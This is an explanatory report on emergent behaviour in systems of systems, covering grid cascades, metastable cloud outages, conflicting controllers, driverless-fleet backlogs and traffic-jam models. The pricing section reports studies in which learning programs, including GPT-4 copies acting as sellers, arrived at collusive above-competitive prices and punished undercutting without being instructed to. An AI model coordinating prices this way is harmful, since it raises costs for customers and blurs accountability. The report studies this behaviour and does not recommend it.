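# Controlling Emergent Behaviour in Systems of Semi-Autonomous Parts

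## What emergent behaviour is, and what controlling it means

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part shows alone. The usual example is a traffic jam. Cars on a motorway slow down where lanes merge or an accident blocks the road, the cars behind them brake, and a queue forms. The queue then has dynamics of its own. It travels backwards because cars leave it at the front while others join at the back. It can grow to several kilometres and persist after its cause is gone. Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues point out in *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems* that the jam also acts on the cars. A driver who reaches the back of it has to brake, whatever speed she had chosen.

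Describing this requires two levels. The micro level describes the individual parts, here each car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The macro level describes the whole they form, such as the length of the queue and how fast its tail moves up the road. Mathematical models of traffic connect the two levels.

### Parts, and systems made of systems

In this report, a part is any connected system that senses, decides and acts, such as a car with its driver, a generator, a trading program or an AI agent. A part is semi-autonomous if it makes its own decisions within limits that people or a higher-level system set and can change. For example, a driver chooses her own speed up to a legal limit, which the road authority can lower.

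Often the parts of a system belong to different owners, who run and change them independently. Engineers call such a whole a system of systems. The standard description is based on five characteristics that the engineer Mark Maier published in 1998, and Adler and colleagues build on it. Operational independence means that each part would still work if it were separated from the others. Managerial independence means that each owner manages and changes a part to suit the owner's own needs. Evolutionary development means that the system is never finished, because parts join, change and retire while the whole keeps running. Geographic distribution means that the parts are in different places and communicate over networks. The fifth characteristic is emergent behaviour.

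A continental power grid has all five. A swarm of weeding robots from a single manufacturer may lack managerial independence, which makes it much easier to control because the manufacturer can reprogram every robot.

### Emergent, expected, harmful

People have long disagreed about what counts as "emergent". In *Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, Bondavalli, Bouchenak and Kopetz (2016) use a test of conceptual novelty, under which a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything a part does in isolation. The length of a traffic queue is emergent because a single car has no queue length. They use the word "resultant" for a sum such as the total weight of the cars, which isn't emergent because each car already has a weight.

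This test does not depend on surprise. Some researchers define emergence by surprise, but then the same event would be emergent for a novice and ordinary for an expert. Bondavalli and colleagues therefore treat expectation as a separate question. They sort emergent effects into four cases, by whether the effect is expected and whether it is beneficial or harmful.

Engineers build systems to produce expected and beneficial emergence. For example, computer clocks can keep correcting one another so that the group keeps good time even when one clock fails. Emergence can also be unexpected and beneficial, as when delivery firms each avoid the busiest hour and so spread traffic over the day without any agreement. Expected and harmful emergence is a design problem with known remedies. Unexpected and harmful emergence is the dangerous case. The book's example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when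 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes with no news to explain it.

An effect can move from one case to another as knowledge grows. Deadlock, a permanent standstill in a computer, is still as emergent as it ever was, but it is no longer surprising. In a booking system, for example, some processes might lock the payment record and then the seat, while others lock the seat and then the payment record. Either kind alone can run for ever without trouble. When both kinds run together, eventually one process holds the payment record and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the payment record, so neither can continue. Operators of early multi-program computers saw machines halt like this and could not explain why. A full explanation came around 1970, and computing students now learn several ways to prevent deadlock.

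### Kinds of emergence by kind of feedback

The fourfold scheme sorts effects by their consequences for people. To intervene, an engineer also needs to know the mechanism, and feedback is the useful concept for this. Feedback is the influence of a system's output on its later input, and it can damp a disturbance (negative feedback) or amplify it (positive feedback). In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm sorts emergence by the feedback involved.

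| Type | Feedback | Example | Can one predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, intentional | none; each part has a fixed role | a clock | yes |
| Ib, unintentional | at most between neighbours | an avalanche on a sand pile | yes |
| IIa, weak and stable | from the whole to the parts, damping | a flock of birds | in principle, not in every detail |
| IIb, weak and unstable | from the whole to the parts, amplifying | a short-lived fad | in principle, not in every detail |
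| IIIa, multiple | damping and amplifying together | repeated bubbles in share prices | no, often chaotic |
| IIIb, adaptive | many loops in an evolving system | new species after a mass extinction | no |
| IV, strong | all of these, and between evolving systems | the origin of life | not even in principle |

Most problems in engineered systems fall in the middle rows. Fromm classes ordinary markets under supply and demand as type IIa because scarcity raises the price, which discourages buyers and eases the shortage. Share prices are type IIIa because two feedback loops run at different speeds. In the short run, people buy because others are buying, which drives the price up further. In the longer run, the high price puts buyers off. Together, the loops produce a series of bubbles of all sizes. By the same reasoning, a traffic jam is type II, because the queue slows the cars that join it.

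Not everyone draws the lines in the same places. Adler and colleagues make the loop from the whole back to its parts a feature of emergence as such, which would leave a clock out altogether. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) turns the first two types into formulas. Write p_i for the state of robot i, u_i for its input, t for time and P for the states of all the robots together. The rate of change of p_i is then

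- type I: f_i(p_i, u_i, t)
- type II: f_i(P, u_i, t)

The only difference is whether a robot's next move depends on the others. This is easy to check with the robots' programs, but the formula classifies some cases differently from Fromm. In a row of falling dominoes, each piece depends on its neighbour, so the row is type II under the formula. Fromm counts such chain reactions as type Ib because no whole acts back on the pieces. The formula is also hard to apply without the programs, since drones that fly a scripted formation and drones that respond to one another can look identical from the ground.

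The broad definition at the start of this section covers all these cases, but the feedback from the whole to its parts matters most for control.

### The vocabulary of control

A thermostat illustrates most of the terms used to describe control. The state of the room is its temperature, which a thermometer measures. The goal is a set temperature, such as 20 °C, and the action is to heat or to stop heating. The thermostat works by negative feedback. Its action changes the temperature, and its next action depends on the new measurement.

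In larger systems, it helps to distinguish the observer, which measures the whole system and summarises its condition, from the controller, which compares that condition with the goal and intervenes. An intervention is any action meant to change emergent behaviour, whether it works on single parts, their rules, their incentives or their connections.

Delay makes control harder than it looks. Imagine an idealised thermostat that can cool as well as heat, and that each minute corrects a fraction k of the gap e between the room and the goal:

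e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t)

The gap dies out for any k between 0 and 2, and with k = 1 it is gone in a minute. Now let the reading arrive one minute late:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

The gap now dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. At k = 1, previously the perfect setting, if the room starts one degree too warm, the gap cycles through +1, +1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. A system is stable if small disturbances die out. One minute of delay has halved the range of k that keeps this system stable, although the room and the heater haven't changed.

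A boiler usually also has a cut-out, which shuts it down above a fixed temperature. The cut-out is an emergency stop, a rule that halts or disconnects activity when a measurement crosses a limit. In markets, an emergency stop is called a circuit breaker. The cut-out protects an invariant, a condition that must hold in every acceptable state of the system. Here, the invariant is that the water never boils. Tenants who plan their winter around the heating rely on its dependability, which is its ability to deliver a service they can justifiably trust. Dependability covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

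### Where the thermostat stops helping

Controlling a system of systems is harder than controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat, because the system has several owners and many parts, and those parts can change their behaviour in response to the control.

The parts of these systems have different owners, whose goals may not agree with any goal for the whole. A controller may have no authority to give orders, and an owner who bears the cost of an improvement may get none of the benefit.

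An information system can be so complex that no individual or design team understands all of it, as Iivari (2016) observes in *Endogenously Emergent Information Systems*. A security risk in such a system may come from the way its components interact rather than from a faulty line of code. More measurement helps only up to a point, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of connected systems. Adler and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to monitor every interaction.

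The third difficulty is that the parts adapt to the control. If a city closes a crowded road, drivers find another one, which may then become crowded. Adler and colleagues warn that the response to an intervention may appear at a different scale, in a different system, or only after a long time. Software makes this problem worse, because an update that lets an operator react at once to a newly discovered risk also changes how thousands of parts behave. It may push the whole system towards a tipping point, a condition beyond which a small further change has a very large effect.

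Controlling emergent behaviour means restricting some of the parts' freedoms and leaving the rest, and most of the problem is deciding which to restrict. Bondavalli and colleagues describe how control from above fails at either extreme. Under complete control, the parts decide nothing, and the controller has to handle every detail that they used to handle. With no constraints at all, the result can be chaos. Bondavalli and colleagues compare the workable middle to an orchestra, in which the conductor sets the tempo and leaves interpretation to the musicians.

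### The DynaSoS roadmap

German researchers have tried to describe that problem systematically in a project called DynaSoS (short for "dynamic systems of systems"). Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, ran it with funding from the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The project's main product is the roadmap by Adler and colleagues.

The team first interviewed 97 people from 83 organisations across farming, manufacturing, mobility, health care, energy and cities. (The project's later journal article, *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”* (2024), reports 103 people from the same 83 organisations, with the six extra people all in the cities group.) A literature search then returned 160 documents. Two researchers screened them separately and kept the 91 papers that at least one of them had accepted. The team extracted 241 research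 challenges from these papers. Workshops, with 17 participants from outside the institute, helped to reduce the material to 24 challenges and six recommendations.

The roadmap is organised expert opinion, with the usual weaknesses. The institute recruited interviewees through its own network of partners, and 72 of the 83 organisations are German. The example systems are imagined ones, years ahead of current practice. The roadmap is good evidence of what engineers in these fields worry about, but it can't show that any remedy works, because the team tested none.

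One of the main unsolved problems, according to Adler and colleagues, is how to notice emergent behaviour and react to it before it creates unacceptable risks. To notice it, engineers need to observe the system at several scales and link the observations, so that they can trace how an event in one component later affects the whole system. They often can't do this in large software systems, even with proper monitoring, because different organisations record related events. The roadmap recommends research on partly automated tools for monitoring and modelling.

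The advice on reacting to emergent behaviour is to act early. Each technical part should behave so that the whole system stays at a safe distance from any tipping point. For instance, software that shifts electricity demand around a grid has to protect the grid from overloads that would cause a blackout. Proving in advance that a system will manage this is hard because a safety case is usually based on collected evidence, and much of the evidence for these systems only becomes available once they are running.

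The roadmap also names fairness, which means an acceptable distribution of benefits and burdens among those affected, under a stated measure. It includes fairness on the grounds that safety engineering has good methods for safety risks, but these do not extend to other values such as fairness and sustainability. Adler and colleagues put such values under a separate heading, value-based engineering, and regard them as harder to grasp than safety, though with less demand for rigorous proof.

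The project's example of city loading bays shows why the gap matters. Sensors monitor the bays, delivery vans receive priority tokens that reserve a bay, emergency vehicles take precedence, and violators pay fines. This scheme could pass a safety analysis that doesn't establish whether a courier with two vans gets a bay as readily as a company with two hundred. The answer also depends on the measure, because giving each van the same waiting time would allocate the bays quite differently from giving each firm the same access.

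## How interactions produce effects nobody designed

Five kinds of interaction have caused well-documented trouble in power grids, cloud computing, markets and fleets of driverless cars. In each, the parts follow rules that make sense for a single part alone. The harm comes from what the parts share, such as a voltage, a queue or a team of human helpers.

### Protection devices that trip one another

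A power plant has relays that disconnect it when the grid voltage gets too high, because overvoltage damages equipment. Each relay protects only its own plant, but disconnecting a plant changes the voltage for the other plants on the grid. If the voltage rises further, another plant's relay may trip too.

Whether this becomes a cascade depends on how close together the thresholds are. Suppose five plants disconnect at 435, 436, 437, 438 and 439 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. At 435 kV the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 436.5 kV. The second then disconnects, which raises it to 438 kV. At that voltage the third and fourth disconnect, which raises it to 441 kV, and the fifth disconnects too. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, the cascade would stop after one plant.

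This is roughly what happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, supplied the framework for a 49-member expert panel from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, this was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

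Losing generators can raise the voltage if they were absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when they carry little load. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, and one that disconnected stopped absorbing altogether.

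Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the last minute and a half from the panel's 472-page report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units cut or lose another 208 MW; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
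| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The trade site Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the power each country was using. That morning the grid had passed the usual security test, which checks whether it would survive the loss of any single element.

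The automatic defences worked as designed but made no difference, because they were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They respond to a shortage by disconnecting customers, which can make an overvoltage worse because lines that carry less load push the voltage up. The panel simulated a grid with more inertia, meaning more heavy rotating machines to resist sudden changes, and found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step. More reserves of reactive power, however, could have prevented the cascade.

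Operators' earlier actions had helped create the conditions for the cascade. In the half hour before the blackout, power had twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff, who operated the reactors by hand, had no time to connect the rest.

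Some parts did not do their job. Some plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, according to Digital Substation. Several large conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by December 2026 Spain's regulator had calculated its first sanctions, for minor infringements. The regulator had opened proceedings for very serious infringements in only three cases, including those of Redeia, the grid operator's parent company, and the power company Iberdrola.

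Even perfect compliance with the rules would have left very little margin between the voltages allowed on the grid and those at which plants could disconnect. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kV on occasion, compared with a limit of 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV, so a plant could obey its rules and still disconnect at a voltage that the grid operator was allowed to reach.

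The operator's own share of the blame is more disputed. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, counts more than one hundred manual switching actions that morning and suggests that they may have obscured the state of the grid. Its criticism of the operator deserves some caution because Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest generators, paid for the review, and because it draws on the panel's earlier factual report.

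Overvoltage caused the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, but the incident was recorded as a blackout with no overvoltage violation in Spain. The voltage there was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a reposted excerpt of the final report, explains that the scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

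### Retries that keep an overload alive

The Iberian cascade ended when nothing was left to disconnect, but an overload in a computer system can continue indefinitely after its trigger is gone.

Effects that nobody designed usually come from behaviour that is sensible for each part. For example, a program that gets no answer from a server tries again, since most failures are brief. But the programs share the server's queue, so each retry makes the others wait a little longer.

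Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and users send 800. Each user's program waits two seconds for an answer, then resends the request once and gives up after another two seconds. The server handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which programs have stopped waiting.

If the server pauses for one second, 800 requests pile up. Nobody waits longer than a second, so nobody retries. The server can process 200 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the backlog in four seconds.

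If the server pauses for five seconds, 4,000 new requests pile up, along with 2,400 retries from programs that timed out after two seconds. The queue now holds 6,400 requests, so a new arrival waits 6.4 seconds. Every program therefore times out and sends its request twice, which brings the load to 1,600 requests a second against a capacity of 1,000. The queue grows by 600 requests a second, and all of the server's answers come too late even though it is working at full speed.

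More generally, let C be the server's capacity, D the rate of new requests and r the number of retries for each one. Once every request times out, the overload sustains itself if

D·(1 + r) > C

In the example this means any D above 500. Between 500 and 1,000 new requests a second, the same server with the same users can either run smoothly or stay stuck. Fixing the original fault doesn't help, so the operator has to either hold new requests below 500 a second until the queue drains or empty the queue. If the operator empties it, retries would continue for two more seconds and build a queue of only 1,200 requests. No one would then wait longer than 1.2 seconds, and service would recover.

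In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Nathan Bronson and three colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They call a system vulnerable if it is running well but a large enough trigger would cause such a failure. Operators often choose to run systems in this vulnerable state because spare capacity costs money.

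Their examples were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, which left open how common the problem was elsewhere. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages over the previous decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, fitted the pattern. Companies mostly publish accounts of large failures, so these numbers don't show what share of all outages are metastable.

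AWS had another such outage in October 2025. It began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, when an automated system deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 AM, and by 2:40 AM customers could reach the database again, but they still couldn't start new virtual servers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how lease renewals overwhelmed the software that manages AWS's servers. The software keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it must keep renewing, and puts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. Renewal requires the DynamoDB database, so while the database was down, leases expired for more than two and a half hours. When it returned, the software tried to renew them across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts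 timed out before they finished, and each failure put another attempt in the queue.

AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and doesn't use the word metastable, but the term fits because the queue of repeated work remained after the trigger had gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM, after several other attempts, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All leases were back by 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault was repaired. A backlog of network settings then caused further delays, and the event didn't end until 2:20 PM.

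### Controllers that correct one another

Large networks have many controllers, and more than one may respond to the same problem. For example, a surge of video traffic can cause delays in a mobile phone network. A traffic router responds by sending data along less crowded paths. A cloud orchestrator, the software that assigns computing work to machines, starts more video servers. A radio controller moves phones from a busy antenna to a quieter one. Any one of these responses might cure the delay. The three controllers are coupled because each changes the delay that the others measure.

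The thermostat arithmetic from the previous section shows what can happen. Let e be the gap between the capacity the service needs and the capacity it has. If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the gap at the same moment, then

e(t+1) = (1 − n·k)·e(t)

One controller with k = 1 closes the gap in a single step. Two overshoot by the full amount, so the gap swings between shortage and surplus forever. With three, a shortage of 100 units becomes a surplus of 200 and then a shortage of 400. Each controller works correctly and would pass a test on its own. Real controllers act at different speeds and hit physical limits, so a real network is unlikely to follow these exact numbers. The stability condition, that n·k must be below 2, is still useful because it depends on the sum of the corrections, which the designer of a single controller cannot see.

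Controllers can also have conflicting goals. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes one controller that increases data throughput by using more resources while another saves energy by switching resources off. This problem can arise in practice in O-RAN, an open design for mobile radio networks, because independent developers can supply control programs for the same antennas. Most existing safeguards follow fixed rules and may block one program's action or undo a change after performance has dropped.

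A decision may also be right when a controller makes it and wrong by the time it takes effect, as happened in the AWS outage. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking whether they still hold. Their paper is a review with an initial design, and they leave experiments for later.

The database's address disappeared on the night of the outage because two copies of the same program, called an Enactor, interfered with each other. Another component regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and the Enactors put these plans into effect. AWS runs three independent Enactors so that the service survives if one fails.

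1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan to the database's address. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor found this old plan on its list for deletion and deleted it, along with every address in it.

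The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so people had to fix it by hand. The redundancy that AWS had added for reliability made this sequence possible, because it let one Enactor overtake another.

Later that morning another automatic system began removing healthy servers. The system tests servers, removes those that fail, and returns them when they pass the next test. This time it brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some failed the tests although they were healthy. It repeatedly removed and returned these servers, and the extra changes overloaded the testing system. The overload delayed the tests and set off an automatic response that removed still more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM, which AWS says stopped the connection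 errors.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

In the cases so far, the parts followed rules that people had written. Programs that learn can end up with a joint behaviour that appears in no one's rules. The best-studied case is pricing, where each seller uses a program that tries prices and keeps those that earn the most. The programs affect each other through the customers, because one seller's price affects another's sales.

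Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their basic simulation, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each seller uses a program that sets its price from 15 options and stores only the last pair of prices. If each seller maximised its own profit given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

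The programs use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated values. Q(s, p) is the estimated long-run profit from charging price p after the pair of prices s. After each period, the program updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit it just made, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over its possible next prices p′. The learning rate α sets how strongly new experience counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs begin by trying many prices at random and gradually settle on those with the highest values. The formula has no term for cooperation, and the programs can't exchange messages.

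The programs nevertheless learned to charge well above 1.47. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' extra profit as a share of what perfect collusion would bring, so 0 percent is competition and 100 percent is monopoly. Two programs typically reached 70 to 90 percent, while three averaged 64 percent and four averaged 56 percent.

To check whether the high prices just meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their old prices. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels deter price cuts by their members in the same way, which suggests that the programs had learned a strategy rather than arrived at high prices by chance.

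The main objection is that learning took too long. Each program has 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible responses, so its table has 3,375 entries, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price a day, 500,000 periods would take about 1,370 years. A seller could train the program in a simulation first, but then it would face unfamiliar rivals in the real market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) and found that collusion broke down when they matched trained programs with rivals the programs hadn't trained against.

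Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how they learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in 2022 that prices moved close to the competitive level when a program also updated its estimates for prices it had not charged, by calculating what those prices would have earned. A seller who understands demand in its market could do this. So one can't assume that every pricing program will collude.

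Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The stations must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

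"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition", a 2020 working paper on German petrol stations, reports that adopting pricing software raised profit margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software, and rose by 28 percent if both did. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which would fit a period of learning. But the study had no access to the software's inner workings, so its makers may have designed it to avoid price wars.

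Large language models weaken the objection about learning time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. In each period the model received recent prices and profits and the notes it had written for itself. Two copies reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, without being instructed to collude. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales.

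The markets were simulated, with a few sellers and steady demand, and the rivals used the same model, which may make it easier for them to anticipate each other. But the experiment shows that a seller no longer needs centuries of trial and error. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because a manager could raise prices across a market by choosing one ordinary sentence over another.

### Too many calls for human help at once

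Many semi-autonomous systems refer uncertain cases to a person. This is cautious for a single driverless car, but it couples the cars in a fleet because they share the people who answer. The fleet's operator can employ far fewer people than it has cars, as long as the cars need help at different times.

An invented fleet of 1,000 cars shows how quickly requests for help can overwhelm the staff who answer them. Each car requests help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Ten people can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and the cars send only 500. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each moving car needs help every five minutes. The staff can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, and each answer lets a car drive for five minutes, so on average only 100 cars are moving (1,200 an hour times one twelfth of an hour). The other 900 are stopped in the road, and a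 car waits about 45 minutes for its answer. Doubling the staff would get only 100 more cars moving.

Something of this kind happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in the city. The cars stopped at junctions, some blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo published its explanation a few days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the requests came in a spike. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much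 smaller.

This is Waymo's own account of its failure, but the mechanism it describes is plausible and unflattering to the company. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because a single car would have got a prompt answer. Waymo's remedy was to tell the cars about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That reduces the load on staff by removing some human checks when the streets are harder to drive than usual.

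## Models that connect the parts to the whole

A company can test one driverless car at a dark junction, but it can't black out a city to test its whole fleet. To predict what many parts will do together, engineers need a model that connects the micro level to the macro level. They commonly use four kinds, and each leaves something out.

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
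|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of individual parts | the rules of each part, their connections and a starting state | one possible history per run | every case that nobody tried |
| Equations for each part | a formula for how a part responds to its neighbours | the conditions under which a disturbance grows | rules that don't fit the formula, and usually the differences between parts |
| Equations for densities and averages | totals or averages, and a relation between them | how a queue, a load or a price changes over time | individual parts, including the extreme ones |
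| Diagrams of influence | which parts affect which others | feedback loops that could cause trouble | amounts and speeds |

### Simulating each part

Simulated parts may follow any rule that someone can program, including random errors and learning. The pricing experiments by Calvano and colleagues were simulations, and so, on a small scale, was the example of five power plants in the previous section. But a run covers only one case. The power plant example gave a full cascade at 1.5 kV per disconnection and none at 0.5 kV, but these two runs don't reveal that the tipping point is exactly 1 kV, the distance between neighbouring thresholds. An engineer could find it by trying more values, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values for each of six unknowns already take a million runs. (Formal verification, which checks all the states a model can reach, avoids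 this sampling but only works for models that are small enough.)

*Runtime Composition in Dynamic System of Systems*, a review of 80 studies by Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), notes that the parts of a system of systems are often black boxes, meaning that outsiders can see their inputs and outputs but not their programs. One response is co-simulation, in which each owner runs a model of its own part and the models exchange only their results. Another is a digital twin, a simulation that receives live data from the real system. The review still lists the gap between models and reality among the field's unresolved tensions.

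### Equations for each part

If the rules are simple enough to write as a formula, algebra can sometimes replace the million runs. One example is the optimal velocity model of traffic, which Japanese physicists developed in the 1990s. In *Structure Stability of Congestion in Traffic Dynamics*, Bando, Hasebe and colleagues (1994) apply it to identical cars on a single-lane ring where nobody can overtake.

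Number the cars so that car n+1 is directly ahead of car n, and let xₙ be the position of car n. The gap in front of car n is xₙ₊₁ − xₙ, ignoring the length of the cars. Each driver has a preferred speed V, which depends only on this gap. It rises as the gap gets wider and levels off at a maximum. Drivers who are slower than their preferred speed accelerate, and drivers who are faster brake:

acceleration = a·[V(gap) − speed]

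The sensitivity a measures how quickly drivers adapt. If the gap stays constant, a driver makes up about 63 percent of the difference in a time of 1/a.

In uniform flow, every gap has the same width h and every car drives at V(h). No driver has a reason to accelerate or brake, so the flow could continue forever. The next step is to test whether it survives a small disturbance.

1. Disturb the flow. Move each car n by a small distance yₙ from its place in the uniform flow. The gap in front of it changes by yₙ₊₁ − yₙ.
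2. Simplify. For small changes, V changes in proportion to the gap. Write f for the slope V′(h), which is the extra speed drivers want per extra unit of gap. Then yₙ″ = a·[f·(yₙ₊₁ − yₙ) − yₙ′], where one prime means a rate of change and two mean an acceleration.
3. Insert a wave, yₙ = e^(ikn + zt). Here i is the square root of −1, t is time, and the wave is 2π/k cars long. The wave grows if the real part of z is positive. Each rate of change multiplies the wave by z, and moving one car ahead multiplies it by e^(ik). This leaves z² + a·z = a·f·(e^(ik) − 1).
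4. Expand for long waves. If k is small, e^(ik) − 1 is close to ik − k²/2. Write z = i·c·k + g·k² and compare the two sides. The terms in k give c = f. The terms in k² give −f² + a·g = −a·f/2, so g = (f/a)·(f − a/2).

The number g determines whether the wave grows, and it is positive if f is greater than a/2. Uniform flow is therefore unstable when

V′(h) > a/2

The quadratic equation in step 3 has a second solution, which always dies out. Without the approximation in step 4, a wave of any length grows if f > a/(1 + cos k), a condition that is harder to meet for shorter waves. So if the longest waves die out, all of them do.

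Drivers who adapt too slowly for the density cause a jam even without an obstacle. If they want to go 1 metre per second faster for each extra metre of gap, a must be at least 2 per second to avoid a jam. Drivers then make up most of any difference between their actual and desired speed within half a second. If they take longer, the gap keeps shrinking while a driver who got too close is still slowing down. She ends up slower than the car ahead, and the driver behind her has to brake harder than she did.

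Because c = f in this solution, the wave passes backwards through the line of cars at a rate of f cars per unit of time.

Bando and colleagues use the preferred speed V(h) = tanh(h − 2) + tanh 2, in arbitrary units. The curve is steepest at h = 2, where its slope is 1. For a = 3 the limit a/2 is 1.5, so the flow is stable at every gap. For a = 1 the limit is 0.5, and the slope exceeds it only at gaps between about 1.12 and 2.88, where the flow is unstable. Traffic is stable outside that range because a small change in the gap hardly changes the preferred speed, which is already near its maximum on an almost empty road and stays very low in dense traffic.

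*On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection of Second-Order Traffic Flow Models* (2008) reaches the same conclusion for realistic relations between speed and distance, so the pattern doesn't depend on the tanh curve. Traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones, and only sufficiently fast adaptation prevents the instability.

The algebra shows whether a small disturbance grows, but not what it grows into. To find out, Bando and colleagues simulated 100 cars on a ring of length 200 with a = 1, and moved one car forward by 0.1. Jams formed, and in the end nearly every car was either in a jam, with a gap of 0.323 and a speed of 0.032, or on open road, with a gap of 3.677 and a speed of 1.896. Both gaps are outside the unstable range, which helps explain why the jams last. About 50 cars were in jams, and runs that began with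 30 or 70 jammed cars also ended with 50.

The average speed in this example barely changes. Half the cars travel at 0.032 and half at 1.896, so their average speed is 0.964, the same as in the uniform flow at h = 2. The match comes from the symmetry of this particular curve, but someone who recorded only the average speed would have missed the jams.

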